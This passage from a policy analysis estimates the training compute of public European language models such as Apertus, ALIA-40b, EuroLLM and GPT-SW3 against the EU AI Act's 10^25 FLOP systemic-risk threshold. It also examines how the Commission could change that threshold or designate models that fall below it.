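GPT-SW3 has almost as many parameters as ALIA-40b, but ALIA-40b took 27 times as much compute, almost entirely because it was trained on more text. Ekgren and colleagues write that finding enough good text is arguably the hardest part of building a model for small languages. Later projects got more text by adding more languages and much more English.

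GPT-SW3 is the only one of the three families whose developers report both training speed and GPU-hours, so its compute estimate can be checked better than the others. The largest model trained at 1.96 × 10^16 FLOP per second on 160 A100s, or 39% utilisation. At that speed, 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP takes 53 days and about 200,000 GPU-hours. The same calculation for the other five sizes, using each model's speed and assuming the same number of tokens, brings the whole family to about 410,000 GPU-hours. The developers estimate 560,000, which they call very rough and probably somewhat high. Some of the difference may also be work discarded after the developers found that the software had failed to mark the ends of documents in early runs. If all 560,000 hours had gone into the largest model at its measured speed, its total would be 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.5% of the threshold.

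The estimate of 8.9 × 10^22 is 11% below the Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. If the Commission follows its usual practice, GPT-SW3 is not a general-purpose AI model, and AI Sweden has none of the duties in this chapter of the Act. The Commission also would not be able to designate GPT-SW3 as a systemic-risk model, because only general-purpose models can have that status.

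That conclusion is weaker than it looks because the criterion is only indicative, and a model with 40 billion parameters that writes several languages as well as code would probably count as general-purpose anyway. The licence allows commercial use, so AI Sweden could not easily rely on the exemption for pure research. The compute estimate is also so close to the criterion's cutoff that a modest error could put it on the other side. The classification makes little practical difference, though, because the provider of an old, openly released model would have few duties either way.

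AI Sweden now works on larger training runs as a partner in OpenEuroLLM. The project's Prelude 9B has less than a quarter of GPT-SW3's parameters but took six times as much compute to train. Researchers still use the smaller GPT-SW3 models. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on improving models for the Nordic languages, includes experiments on the 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameter versions.

### If the inputs are wrong

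Because 6ND is a product, a 30% error in either input changes the result by 30%, and errors in the same direction compound. If both true values were 30% higher than the published ones, the compute would be 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 times the estimate, and if both were 30% lower, it would be about half the estimate. The next table gives the results as shares of the threshold.

| Model | Both inputs 30% lower | Estimate | One input 30% higher | Both inputs 30% higher |
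|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2.7% | 5.6% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| ALIA-40b | 12% | 24% | 31% | 40% |
| GPT-SW3 40B | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Errors of this size would not bring any of the models near the systemic-risk threshold. Only GPT-SW3 could cross the lower criterion of 10^23 FLOP, since 30% more tokens would put it at 1.2 × 10^23. EuroLLM-9B stays above 10^23 even if both of its inputs are 30% too high, and EuroLLM-1.7B stays below it in every case.

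An error in both inputs is also unlikely, because anyone can download these models and count the parameters. Outsiders do have to trust the published token counts. At its actual size, ALIA-40b would have needed 41 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, over four times the published number. EuroLLM-22B would have needed 74 trillion.

For ALIA-40b, compute that 6ND leaves out could matter more than errors in the parameter and token counts. On the most pessimistic assumptions, synthetic data could have quadrupled Prelude's total, and quadrupling ALIA's would bring it to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the threshold. But the Barcelona centre set out to collect human-written text for the main run, and it left out the synthetic part of a mixed public dataset it drew on. Most of the synthetic text was used for fine-tuning, and the centre has published those datasets, so the compute used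 to generate the published text does not count toward the threshold.

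## How close is Apertus to the threshold?

Apertus is the closest of the five projects to the threshold. Its largest model had taken about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train by its first release in September 2025, and about 7.1 × 10^24 by version 1.5 in July 2026. The later total is 71% of the threshold and three times as much as ALIA-40b. Both totals cover only the main training, so the developers' other work on the model also matters to how close it is to the threshold.

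### The first version

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The Commission's formula gives:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

About 300 billion of those tokens were left out of the prediction task to stop the model from memorising text word for word. The model still processed them, so they belong in the count.

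The developers' figure is 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% higher than the 6ND estimate. They calculated it with a short script that adds up the model's operations. Almost all of the difference comes from attention, which 6ND ignores. The script counts a comparison between every pair of tokens in the 4,096-token context, which adds 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Half of those comparisons are unnecessary, and the total without them is 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Two smaller differences nearly cancel out. The published dimensions give 70.6 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, but the script leaves out the input table, which has 1.07 billion.

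A later paper from the project, *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), describes small models derived from Apertus and gives much lower compute figures. It lists 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, while the Commission's formula gives 7.2 × 10^23. Most of the paper's training figures fit three operations per parameter per token instead of six, so it apparently counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. The Act counts them as two, so these figures need doubling for comparison with the threshold. By the paper's method, even Apertus 1.5 would seem to be at only 36% of the threshold.

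### What the GPU-hours show

The developers trained Apertus on GH200 chips, which combine an ordinary processor with a GPU about as fast as an H100. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 70B run took roughly three months and over six million GPU-hours. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also give about six million, excluding failures and downtime.

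At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, six million GPU-hours would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer using this assumption would have concluded that the first version of Apertus was already over the threshold.

On 4,096 GPUs, each chip processed 723 tokens per second, just under a third of its peak speed. Coles and colleagues found that communication between chips became the main bottleneck at this scale. Going from 32 GPUs to 4,096 reduced each chip's efficiency by about a fifth.

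The training speed also provides a check on the token count without any FLOP formula. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, six million GPU-hours are enough to process 15.6 trillion tokens, close to the published 15 trillion. To reach the threshold in the first run, the developers would have needed about 23.8 trillion tokens and over nine million GPU-hours.

Crashes wasted some compute. The developers saved the model every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full scale, and after a crash they had to repeat everything since the last save. If the run crashed every four hours, it lost about 5% of its work, or 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Lost work contributes nothing to the finished model, so it probably does not count toward the threshold under the Commission's general rule.

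### Training after the main run

The developers then extended the context window from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens in four phases, training on 225 billion tokens in total. This took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP including attention, or 1.2% of the threshold.

Fine-tuning took far less compute. The developers used about 4.2 million examples, which at 1,000 tokens each would be 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass. The next stage teaches the model to prefer better answers. For this, the developers had five other open models and Apertus write about 20 answers to each of about 380,000 uncontroversial prompts, and kept two per prompt. Under the Commission's rule on discarded synthetic data, the compute for all 20 would count if the data were private. At 1,000 tokens per answer, generating them took only about 10^21 FLOP. A smaller set of controversial prompts would add little.

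### Does version 1.5 start from zero?

The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, a model card that also covers the 70B model, describes version 1.5 as continued training of version 1.0. The 70B model received two trillion more tokens, a mix of text, images and audio, which brought its total to 17 trillion. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the release announcement from the organisation that hosts Apertus internationally, gives the same increase. The combined compute is:

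6 × 70 × 10^9 × 17 × 10^12 ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP

If only the new training counted, the training compute would be 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of the threshold. Whether Apertus 1.5 is close to the threshold therefore depends on whether the compute from both training rounds is added together.

Sources differ on whether Apertus 1.5 is a new model. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, says the team improved the first release "rather than introducing an entirely new model". *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by AIAL, a Dublin research group that grades AI Act disclosures, records it as a new model. The developers' disclosure, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), lists model dependencies as "N/A", although version 1.5 began with the parameters of version 1.0.

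The compute count is the same no matter who is right. Under the Commission's guidelines, later training adds to the same model's total, and a new model's total includes the compute behind the parameters it started from, so the original 15 trillion tokens count either way. The institute's summary also gives the size of the training data as the combined 17 trillion tokens.

The 8-billion-parameter model is a separate case because the developers trained it from scratch alongside the larger one. Its training has now used 19 trillion tokens and 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if the Commission added the two models' compute together, the total would be 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold.

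### What the 17 trillion tokens may leave out

The model card for version 1.5 gives no FLOP figure, and the developers had not yet published the technical report with the training details when the model was released. Some of the compute is therefore unknown, but most of it can be bounded.

The two trillion new tokens may not include images and audio. The model card implies that they do, but the institute's summary lists 17 trillion tokens under text alone and gives images and audio separately, as at most a billion images and a million hours of sound. The model uses 40 tokens per second of audio, so a million hours is 144 billion tokens. A billion images would add a trillion if each took 1,000 tokens. Training once on all the images and audio would take about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

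Version 1.5 can process 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as version 1.0. At that length, attention takes about 1.0 × 10^12 FLOP per token, two and a half times as much as all the parameters take. An extra 100 billion tokens at full length would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total. The developers would have needed about 1.7 trillion such tokens to reach the threshold. For version 1.0, they used only 29 billion tokens at the longest setting.

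The institute confirms that it created synthetic data for training but does not say how much. It plans to publish its reworked datasets, and compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count toward the threshold. If a 70-billion-parameter model had written all two trillion new tokens and the developers had kept them private, generating them would add 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

**Reasoning and tool use.** Version 1.5 has an optional thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering, and the developers trained it to use external tools better. The model card does not describe the training method. Reinforcement learning would be the most compute-intensive option, at about eight FLOP per parameter per token including the generation of answers, or 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token for this model.

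A fairly pessimistic estimate starts from 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP for training on the 17 trillion tokens, including the necessary attention computation. Adding the long-context training of version 1.0 and the allowances above for images, audio, long contexts and synthetic data brings the total to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching the threshold would take another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for reinforcement learning on 2.9 trillion tokens, or about 290 million answers of 10,000 tokens each. An academic project is very unlikely to have done that much reinforcement learning for a mid-cycle update, so Apertus 1.5 is almost certainly below the threshold.

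### How much margin is left

The Commission permits an error of up to 30%. If the true compute were 30% above the simple estimate of 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be 9.3 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. Including the compute for attention brings the result closer to the threshold. The next table gives compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Method | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 | Version 1.5 plus 30% | Further tokens to reach the threshold |
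|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 6.3 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 6.8 trillion |
| Detailed count with necessary attention only | 6.5 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 6.1 trillion |
| Developers' script | 6.7 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 5.2 trillion |

The upper figure, calculated by the developers' method, is within 1% of the threshold. Adding the long-context training of version 1.0, counted the same way, raises it to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If the developers reported their compute on this basis, the figure would be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just inside the range where the Commission's "reasonably likely" test applies.

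Apertus is unlikely to have crossed the threshold, because the main inputs are well known. The published model confirms the parameter count, and the GPU-hours support the token count for version 1.0, which accounts for most of the compute. The main uncertainty is how much compute the later training used, but even generous estimates leave the total below the threshold with some margin.

The developers would have to train a model of this size on another 6.8 trillion tokens to reach the threshold by the Commission's formula, or 5.2 trillion by their own script. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, now that the system is working well, training on the original 15 trillion tokens would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. At that rate, another 6.8 trillion would take about 41 days.

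The 70B model could also cross the threshold over several training runs, because the compute accumulates. By the Commission's formula, it would stay below the threshold after three more updates of two trillion tokens each, and a fourth would take it over. By the developers' script, the third would take it over. The duty to notify the Commission would apply even if the update that crossed the threshold was small.

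### What the developers say about systemic risk

The institute's summary does not mention systemic risk, and the Commission's template for it has no field for the subject. The developers name no representative in the EU, although the template has a field for providers from outside the EU to name one. This suggests that they consider Apertus covered by the open-source exemption, and so not a systemic-risk model, though they may have just left the field empty.

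Imanol Schlag, who leads the project with Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, told EPFL that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That aim is relevant because the European Commission reserves systemic-risk status for the most advanced models and those with an equivalent impact, but it is not evidence of what the model can do.

The institute has not signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. The developers tested by hand whether version 1.0 would help with dangerous tasks, including ones involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that they found nothing that justified delaying the release. They did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards, because they consider this a task for whoever deploys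 the model. If the model were classified as having systemic risk, the developers themselves would have to reduce systemic risks.

### All the models compared

The table below gives the compute for each model's main training only, calculated as 6ND from the developers' parameter and token figures. The parameter counts for Apertus and GPT-SW3 are rounded.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND, in FLOP | Share of threshold | Source of N and D |
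|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% | Swiss AI Initiative, model card |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
| ALIA-40b, 2026 version | 40.434 billion | 9.83 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% | N: ALIA-40b model card; D: BSC-LT |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10^23 | 9.1% | Swiss AI Initiative, model card |
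| Apertus 1.0 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2% | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.639 billion | 4.1 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 5.6% | EuroLLM-22B technical report and model card |
| Prelude 9B | 9.095 billion | 10.0 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5.5% | OpenEuroLLM, model card |
| EuroLLM-9B | 9.153 billion | 4.04 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2.2% | Martins, Alves and colleagues |
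| GPT-SW3 40B | 40 billion | 0.372 trillion | 8.9 × 10^22 | 0.9% | Ekgren and colleagues |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 1.657 billion | 4.0 trillion | 4.0 × 10^22 | 0.4% | Martins, Fernandes and colleagues |

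## Could the next public models cross the threshold, or could the threshold move?

OpenEuroLLM's next model will probably stay well below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It is a dense model with 32 billion parameters, and training it on as many tokens as Prelude 9B would take about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 19% of the threshold. A successor to Apertus could cross the threshold much more easily, because the current version, Apertus 1.5, is already at 71%. The European Commission can also change the threshold, and a 30% cut would put Apertus 1.5 above it.

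### OpenEuroLLM's 32-billion-parameter model

OpenEuroLLM had only just started training this model in December 2026. On its page about Prelude, the consortium describes the model as "in its opening bars" and gives no token count. By the Commission's formula, each trillion tokens takes 1.92 × 10^23 FLOP, so the total depends on how much text the consortium uses.

| Training tokens | Same amount as | 6ND, in FLOP | Share of threshold |
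|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 trillion | EuroLLM-22B | 7.9 × 10^23 | 7.9% |
| 10 trillion | Prelude 9B | 1.9 × 10^24 | 19% |
| 17 trillion | Apertus 1.5 70B | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| 36 trillion | the most in any of the Commission's examples | 6.9 × 10^24 | 69% |
| 52 trillion | none of these models | 1.0 × 10^25 | 100% |

OpenEuroLLM could reach 52 trillion tokens by repeating text, as the Barcelona centre did for ALIA-40b, but it would have little reason to, because a developer with that much compute would normally build a larger model instead. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026), a study done for the project, provides small-scale evidence for this. The smallest model in the study, with 47.6 million parameters, soon stopped improving with more training text, while the larger ones kept improving.

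Outsiders may be able to follow the token count during training. The consortium has a public progress tracker for all its training runs, and OpenEuroLLM labelled each saved version of Prelude with its training step. Multiplying the step by the tokens per step gives the total so far, which was 1.05 trillion tokens at step 124,800.

### What ten million GPU-hours can buy

In December 2025 the consortium received over ten million GPU-hours on four European supercomputers: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. OpenEuroLLM (2025) calls itself the first AI project to get "strategic access" to several of these centres. The grant's total compute depends on which chips are used. Leonardo has A100s, MareNostrum 5 has H100s, and Jupiter has GH200s, which are about as fast as H100s. The estimates in the next table are based on an assumed 40% utilisation and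 peak speeds of 312 trillion FLOP per second for an A100 and 989 trillion for an H100.

| If all the hours were on | Ten million GPU-hours, in FLOP | Hours for the 32B model on 10 trillion tokens | Hours to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s | 4.5 × 10^24 | 4.3 million | 22 million |
| H100-class chips | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.3 million | 7.0 million |

On the faster chips, then, the grant could in principle take one model past the threshold, but only with fairly good utilisation. At the 28% the Barcelona centre achieved with a 7-billion-parameter model on MareNostrum 5, ten million hours would come to almost exactly 10^25 FLOP.

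In practice, no single run will get the whole grant. The announcement does not specify how the hours are split among the four machines, but an equal split would give each machine 2.5 million. That would provide 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP on each of the two faster machines, about 1.1 × 10^24 on Leonardo and 1.4 × 10^24 on LUMI, whose AMD chips are rated slightly faster than A100s. All four together would provide 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

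A training run normally stays on one supercomputer because its chips have to exchange results at every step. OpenEuroLLM could still move a partly trained model from one supercomputer to another, and it has built its software partly to avoid depending on a single one. The compute used on each would count towards the model's total.

Experiments will also take a share of the grant. The consortium wants to use it mainly to prepare its flagship models, which includes testing design choices on smaller ones. Such tests add up quickly. To find the best learning rate (how strongly each batch of text adjusts the parameters) and batch size, Ajroldi and colleagues tried at least 15 combinations on LUMI for each pairing of model size and amount of text. One run of their largest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens takes 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. To compare mixtures of languages, the consortium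 has also trained a series of two-billion-parameter models on four trillion tokens. Each of those takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so eleven of them use almost as much compute as Prelude's main run. Under the Commission's guidelines, none of this research counts towards the 32B model's training compute, but it still uses GPU-hours.

The remaining hours have to cover several models. AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM secures strategic access to multiple supercomputers* (2025) says the hours are for "a family" of models, and the consortium also plans new versions of Poro, an existing model family. Prelude has probably used about a million hours already, since its training probably began after the project's earlier grant on Leonardo ended. That grant ran from May to November 2025, according to Jan Hajič's slides for a June 2025 meeting in Poznań.

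OpenEuroLLM could use more compute than the grant provides. In March 2026 it said it would need more, and Hajič, who leads the project, named this as a significant challenge for the final models. Time is also limited, because the project ends on 31 January 2028, according to AI Sweden. A run on 1,024 A100s, as many as Prelude used, would take about two and a half years to reach the threshold at 40% utilisation. The same number of H100s would take nine and a half months, so a run on one of the faster machines could reach the threshold before the project ends if the consortium obtained enough hours.

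### What the other projects would need

EuroLLM's grant of two million GPU-hours on Jupiter is too small to take its planned multimodal model over the threshold. At 40% utilisation, the grant would provide 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the team starts from EuroLLM-22B, that model's training compute brings the total to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 34% of the threshold. Even at 100% utilisation, the total would be 77% of the threshold.

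The Barcelona centre would need a much bigger training run to cross the threshold with a successor to ALIA-40b. Doubling both the parameters and the training text would quadruple the compute to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still just short of the threshold. With the same amount of text, a successor would cross it at about 170 billion parameters.

To exceed 10^25 FLOP, a new Apertus would need only 20% more parameters and 20% more text than version 1.5, or about 98 billion parameters with the same 17 trillion tokens. Either increase would be ordinary for a new generation of models, so a full successor to Apertus is the most likely of these projects to cross the threshold.

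EUROPA, another European project, has a more ambitious aim. *Europa chce własnego ChataGPT. Jedna kluczowa różnica* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes it as a frontier-class model for the EU's 24 official languages. If "frontier-class" means comparable to the leading companies' models, its developers should expect training to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

### When the duty to notify starts

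A developer planning a training run above 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission under Article 52 of the AI Act. The two weeks start before training, once the developer has settled the parameter count and the number of tokens.

A grant of machine time does not by itself trigger the duty to notify, because the threshold applies to each model separately. OpenEuroLLM's ten million hours could amount to more than 10^25 FLOP, but the consortium had no plan to use them all for one model, so it had nothing to notify. A detailed application can trigger the duty if it shows how much compute a single model will take. For example, a request for enough hours to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 24 trillion tokens shows that the model will take about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

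Plans close to the threshold are harder to judge. Training the 32B model on about 40 trillion tokens would take 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the Commission's "reasonably likely" test begins to apply.

A decision to extend an existing model can also start the two-week notification period. Suppose the Apertus developers decided to train version 1.5 on another seven trillion tokens and began the same day. The notification would be due two weeks later, although the model would not cross the threshold by the Commission's formula until about six weeks after training began.

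### Training someone else's model further

A public project could also save compute by starting from another developer's open model. It would then become a provider itself only if it changed the model significantly. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

If a new developer trains all the parameters of a dense model at a similar context length, it meets the test by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. That would be about 1.4 trillion tokens for EuroLLM-22B, 3.3 trillion for Prelude or ALIA-40b, and 5.7 trillion for Apertus 1.5 70B. Fine-tuning a model for a particular task takes far fewer tokens. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test now, but more in future.

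The European Commission is building its EU LLM, which is meant to cover all the official EU languages better, on an existing European open-source model. If that model were EuroLLM-22B and the Commission trained it further with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's own test would give it a provider's duties if it placed the result on the market, but only for its modification.

The guidelines have fallback figures for when the new developer cannot be expected to know or estimate the original compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other models it is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. When developers publish their parameter and token counts, anyone who builds on their work can calculate the limit from those counts instead. For Apertus 1.5 70B, the calculated limit is about 70 times the fallback.

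This matters most for a project that wants to adapt a leading company's open model. If the original has systemic risk and the modification meets the test, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, and the public project takes on the systemic-risk duties. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a project could add up to 10^25 FLOP, or about seven million H100 hours at 40% utilisation, without meeting the test. If the original compute were unknown, the limit would be 2.3 million hours. EuroLLM's whole grant on Jupiter would fall just below this lower limit.

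The one-third test also leaves a possible gap. If one organisation added 30% to Apertus 1.5's compute and a second then added 30% to the new total, the model's training compute would reach 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither organisation would have exceeded the one-third figure. The Commission could still treat the second as a provider, because the figure is only indicative and the underlying criterion is how much the modification changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

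### How the threshold could change

Under Article 51(3), the European Commission would amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of law it adopts without the full legislative procedure. The European Parliament or the Council can block it within three months, or six if either extends the period. The 10^23 criterion is easier to change because it appears only in the Commission's own guidelines.

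The Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the threshold, and they can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers achieve the same capabilities with less compute, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper, so more developers can reach it with models that are not among the most advanced, which is an argument for raising the threshold.

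The case for a higher threshold seems stronger, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The leading companies also benefit from better algorithms, so if they keep using more compute as well, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will fall further behind theirs. The best argument for a lower threshold is distillation, since a small model can learn from a much stronger one whose training compute does not count toward the small model's total.

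The next table shows each model's compute as a share of the current threshold and of three alternatives, which are illustrations, not proposals. The figure for OpenEuroLLM's 32B model assumes ten trillion training tokens.

| Model | Threshold of 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 (present) | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 714% | 143% | 71% | 7.1% |
| ALIA-40b, 2026 version | 238% | 48% | 24% | 2.4% |
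| OpenEuroLLM 32B | 192% | 38% | 19% | 1.9% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 91% | 18% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 56% | 11% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Prelude 9B | 55% | 11% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-SW3 40B | 9% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

If the Commission halved the threshold, only Apertus 1.5 70B would be above it. A tenfold cut would add ALIA-40b and probably OpenEuroLLM's 32B model, but Prelude and EuroLLM-22B would still be well below. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, Apertus would need 14 times its present compute to reach it. The Commission could still individually designate a public model below the threshold.

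A lower threshold would probably apply to models already on the market, because Article 51(2) refers to the compute "used for" a model's training and does not mention when the training took place. A delegated act could, however, include a transition period. If the threshold fell below the compute used to train Apertus, its developers would have to notify the Commission and either accept the extra duties or show that the model is not among the most advanced.

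## When may the Commission designate a model below the threshold?

The European Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Publicly funded models are eligible like any others. The main legal uncertainty is whether wide use alone is enough. On the most convincing reading of the Act, it is not, although a model does not have to match the leading ones.

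### Equivalent to what?

The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the leading models improve, and the European Commission confirms in its guidelines that the standard is not fixed. A model could therefore be eligible for designation at release and ineligible a year later without having changed.

The Act's preamble implies a lower standard. Its paragraph on classification, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, compares a model with capabilities or an impact "captured by the set threshold". A model would then only have to match a typical model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal critique of the Act's concept of systemic risk, puts the number of models above the threshold at around 25 in 2025. These can hardly all have been among the most advanced models.

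Article 51 should prevail because recitals (the numbered paragraphs of the preamble) help to interpret EU law but cannot override its provisions. The Commission should compare the model with the leading models at the time of its decision.

### The seven criteria

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, the law firm's copy of Annex XIII, lists seven criteria that the Commission "shall take into account".

| Criterion | How the annex measures it | What it adds to model size |
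|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | Their number | Nothing |
| (b) Training data | Quality or size, for example in tokens | Quality |
| (c) Training compute | FLOP, or estimated cost, time or energy use | Nothing |
| (d) Modalities | Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Whether the model handles images or biological sequences, for example |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | Tasks it can do without more training, adaptability, autonomy, scalability, tools | What the model can do |
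| (f) Impact through reach | A presumption from 10,000 registered business users in the EU | How many businesses use it |
| (g) End-users | The number of registered users, with no set figure | How many people use it |

Parameters, data size and compute largely measure the same thing. Any two of them give the third by the six-FLOP rule, and the estimates of cost, time and energy are only substitutes for a compute count. If the Commission treated parameters, data size and compute as three separate findings, it would count the same fact three times. For a model below the threshold, that fact normally weighs against designation.

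The annex does not specify whether to count all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters or only those used for each token. Data quality adds information that compute alone does not capture, since better text can make a model more capable for the same compute.

A model's modalities matter because they affect what it can do. The annex gives biological sequences as an example, presumably because a model that can design them might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The annex also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality, but Article 51 contains only one compute threshold for all modalities, so for now the Commission would have to decide what counts as advanced in speech or video.

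Benchmarks and evaluations are the most direct evidence of capabilities. In an FAQ answer about AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, the European Commission writes that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. In an earlier Q&A, the Commission wrote that a less advanced model may pose systemic risk through, for example, scaffolding, which is software around a model that helps it carry out longer tasks.

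This makes openly released models harder to assess, because anyone who downloads one can connect it to tools and build scaffolding for it without telling the developer. A fair evaluation would give the model the kind of tools people can realistically add.

The presumption at 10,000 business users is much weaker than the one at 10^25 FLOP. It establishes only that the model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach, which is one of seven criteria, and does not give the model systemic-risk status. The annex does not limit the count of end-users to the EU and sets no figure for it, although Carey mentions one million.

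The annex gives no weights either. Carey finds it unclear whether the criteria are exhaustive or the Commission can select from them and, if it can select, how it should balance them. The wording requires the Commission to consider all seven, but recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so a model need not score highly on each. The list is probably exhaustive, because the Act lets the Commission update the criteria by delegated act, a power it would hardly need if it could add new ones case by case.

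### Own initiative or qualified alert

The Commission has two powers to designate a model, according to *Article 52*, a copy of the procedural rules published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The power in Article 52(4) is based on Annex XIII, so it applies to models below the threshold. Article 52(1) covers models that the Commission should have been notified about but wasn't.

The difference between Article 52(1) and Article 52(4) could matter for Apertus, which is at about 71% of the threshold. If its developers had miscounted and crossed 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission, the Commission could designate the model under Article 52(1) without relying on Annex XIII. According to the guidelines, the extra duties would then apply from the moment the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities, and the developers could face a fine for failing to notify. Under Article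 52(4), the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision.

A qualified alert from the scientific panel can prompt the European Commission to designate a model under Article 52(4), but the Commission can also do so without one. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel, so an alert needs at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

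The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives two grounds for an alert. The panel may suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for systemic-risk status in Article 51. Article 52(4) mentions only the first ground. An alert meant to lead to designation should therefore describe a specific risk and give the relevant facts and reasons. A user count alone would hardly be enough. This limits the panel more than the Commission, which can always act on its own initiative and use what the panel has told it.

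### How the Commission can get evidence

A qualified alert also strengthens the Commission's legal basis for using its investigative powers. Under Article 91, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request documents and information from a provider. The AI Office can also evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

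Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 neatly fits the case where the Commission is still deciding whether a model should have systemic-risk status. Article 91 covers information the Commission needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, allows it to evaluate a model for the same purpose if that information is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of models "with systemic risk". Taken literally, the second ground is circular, since the Commission would have to designate a model before it could test whether to designate it.

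This is much less of a problem after a qualified alert, because Article 90 allows the Commission to use these powers to assess the matter the panel raised. Without an alert, the Commission could reasonably argue that it cannot assess compliance until it knows which duties the provider has, but a provider could contest this.

The gap matters less for open models, because the AI Office can download the parameters and run its own tests without using legal powers. It would still need the provider to supply unpublished information, such as the number of registered users. Before requesting this information, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

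*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed rules for evaluations. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to source code and the hosting infrastructure. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests.

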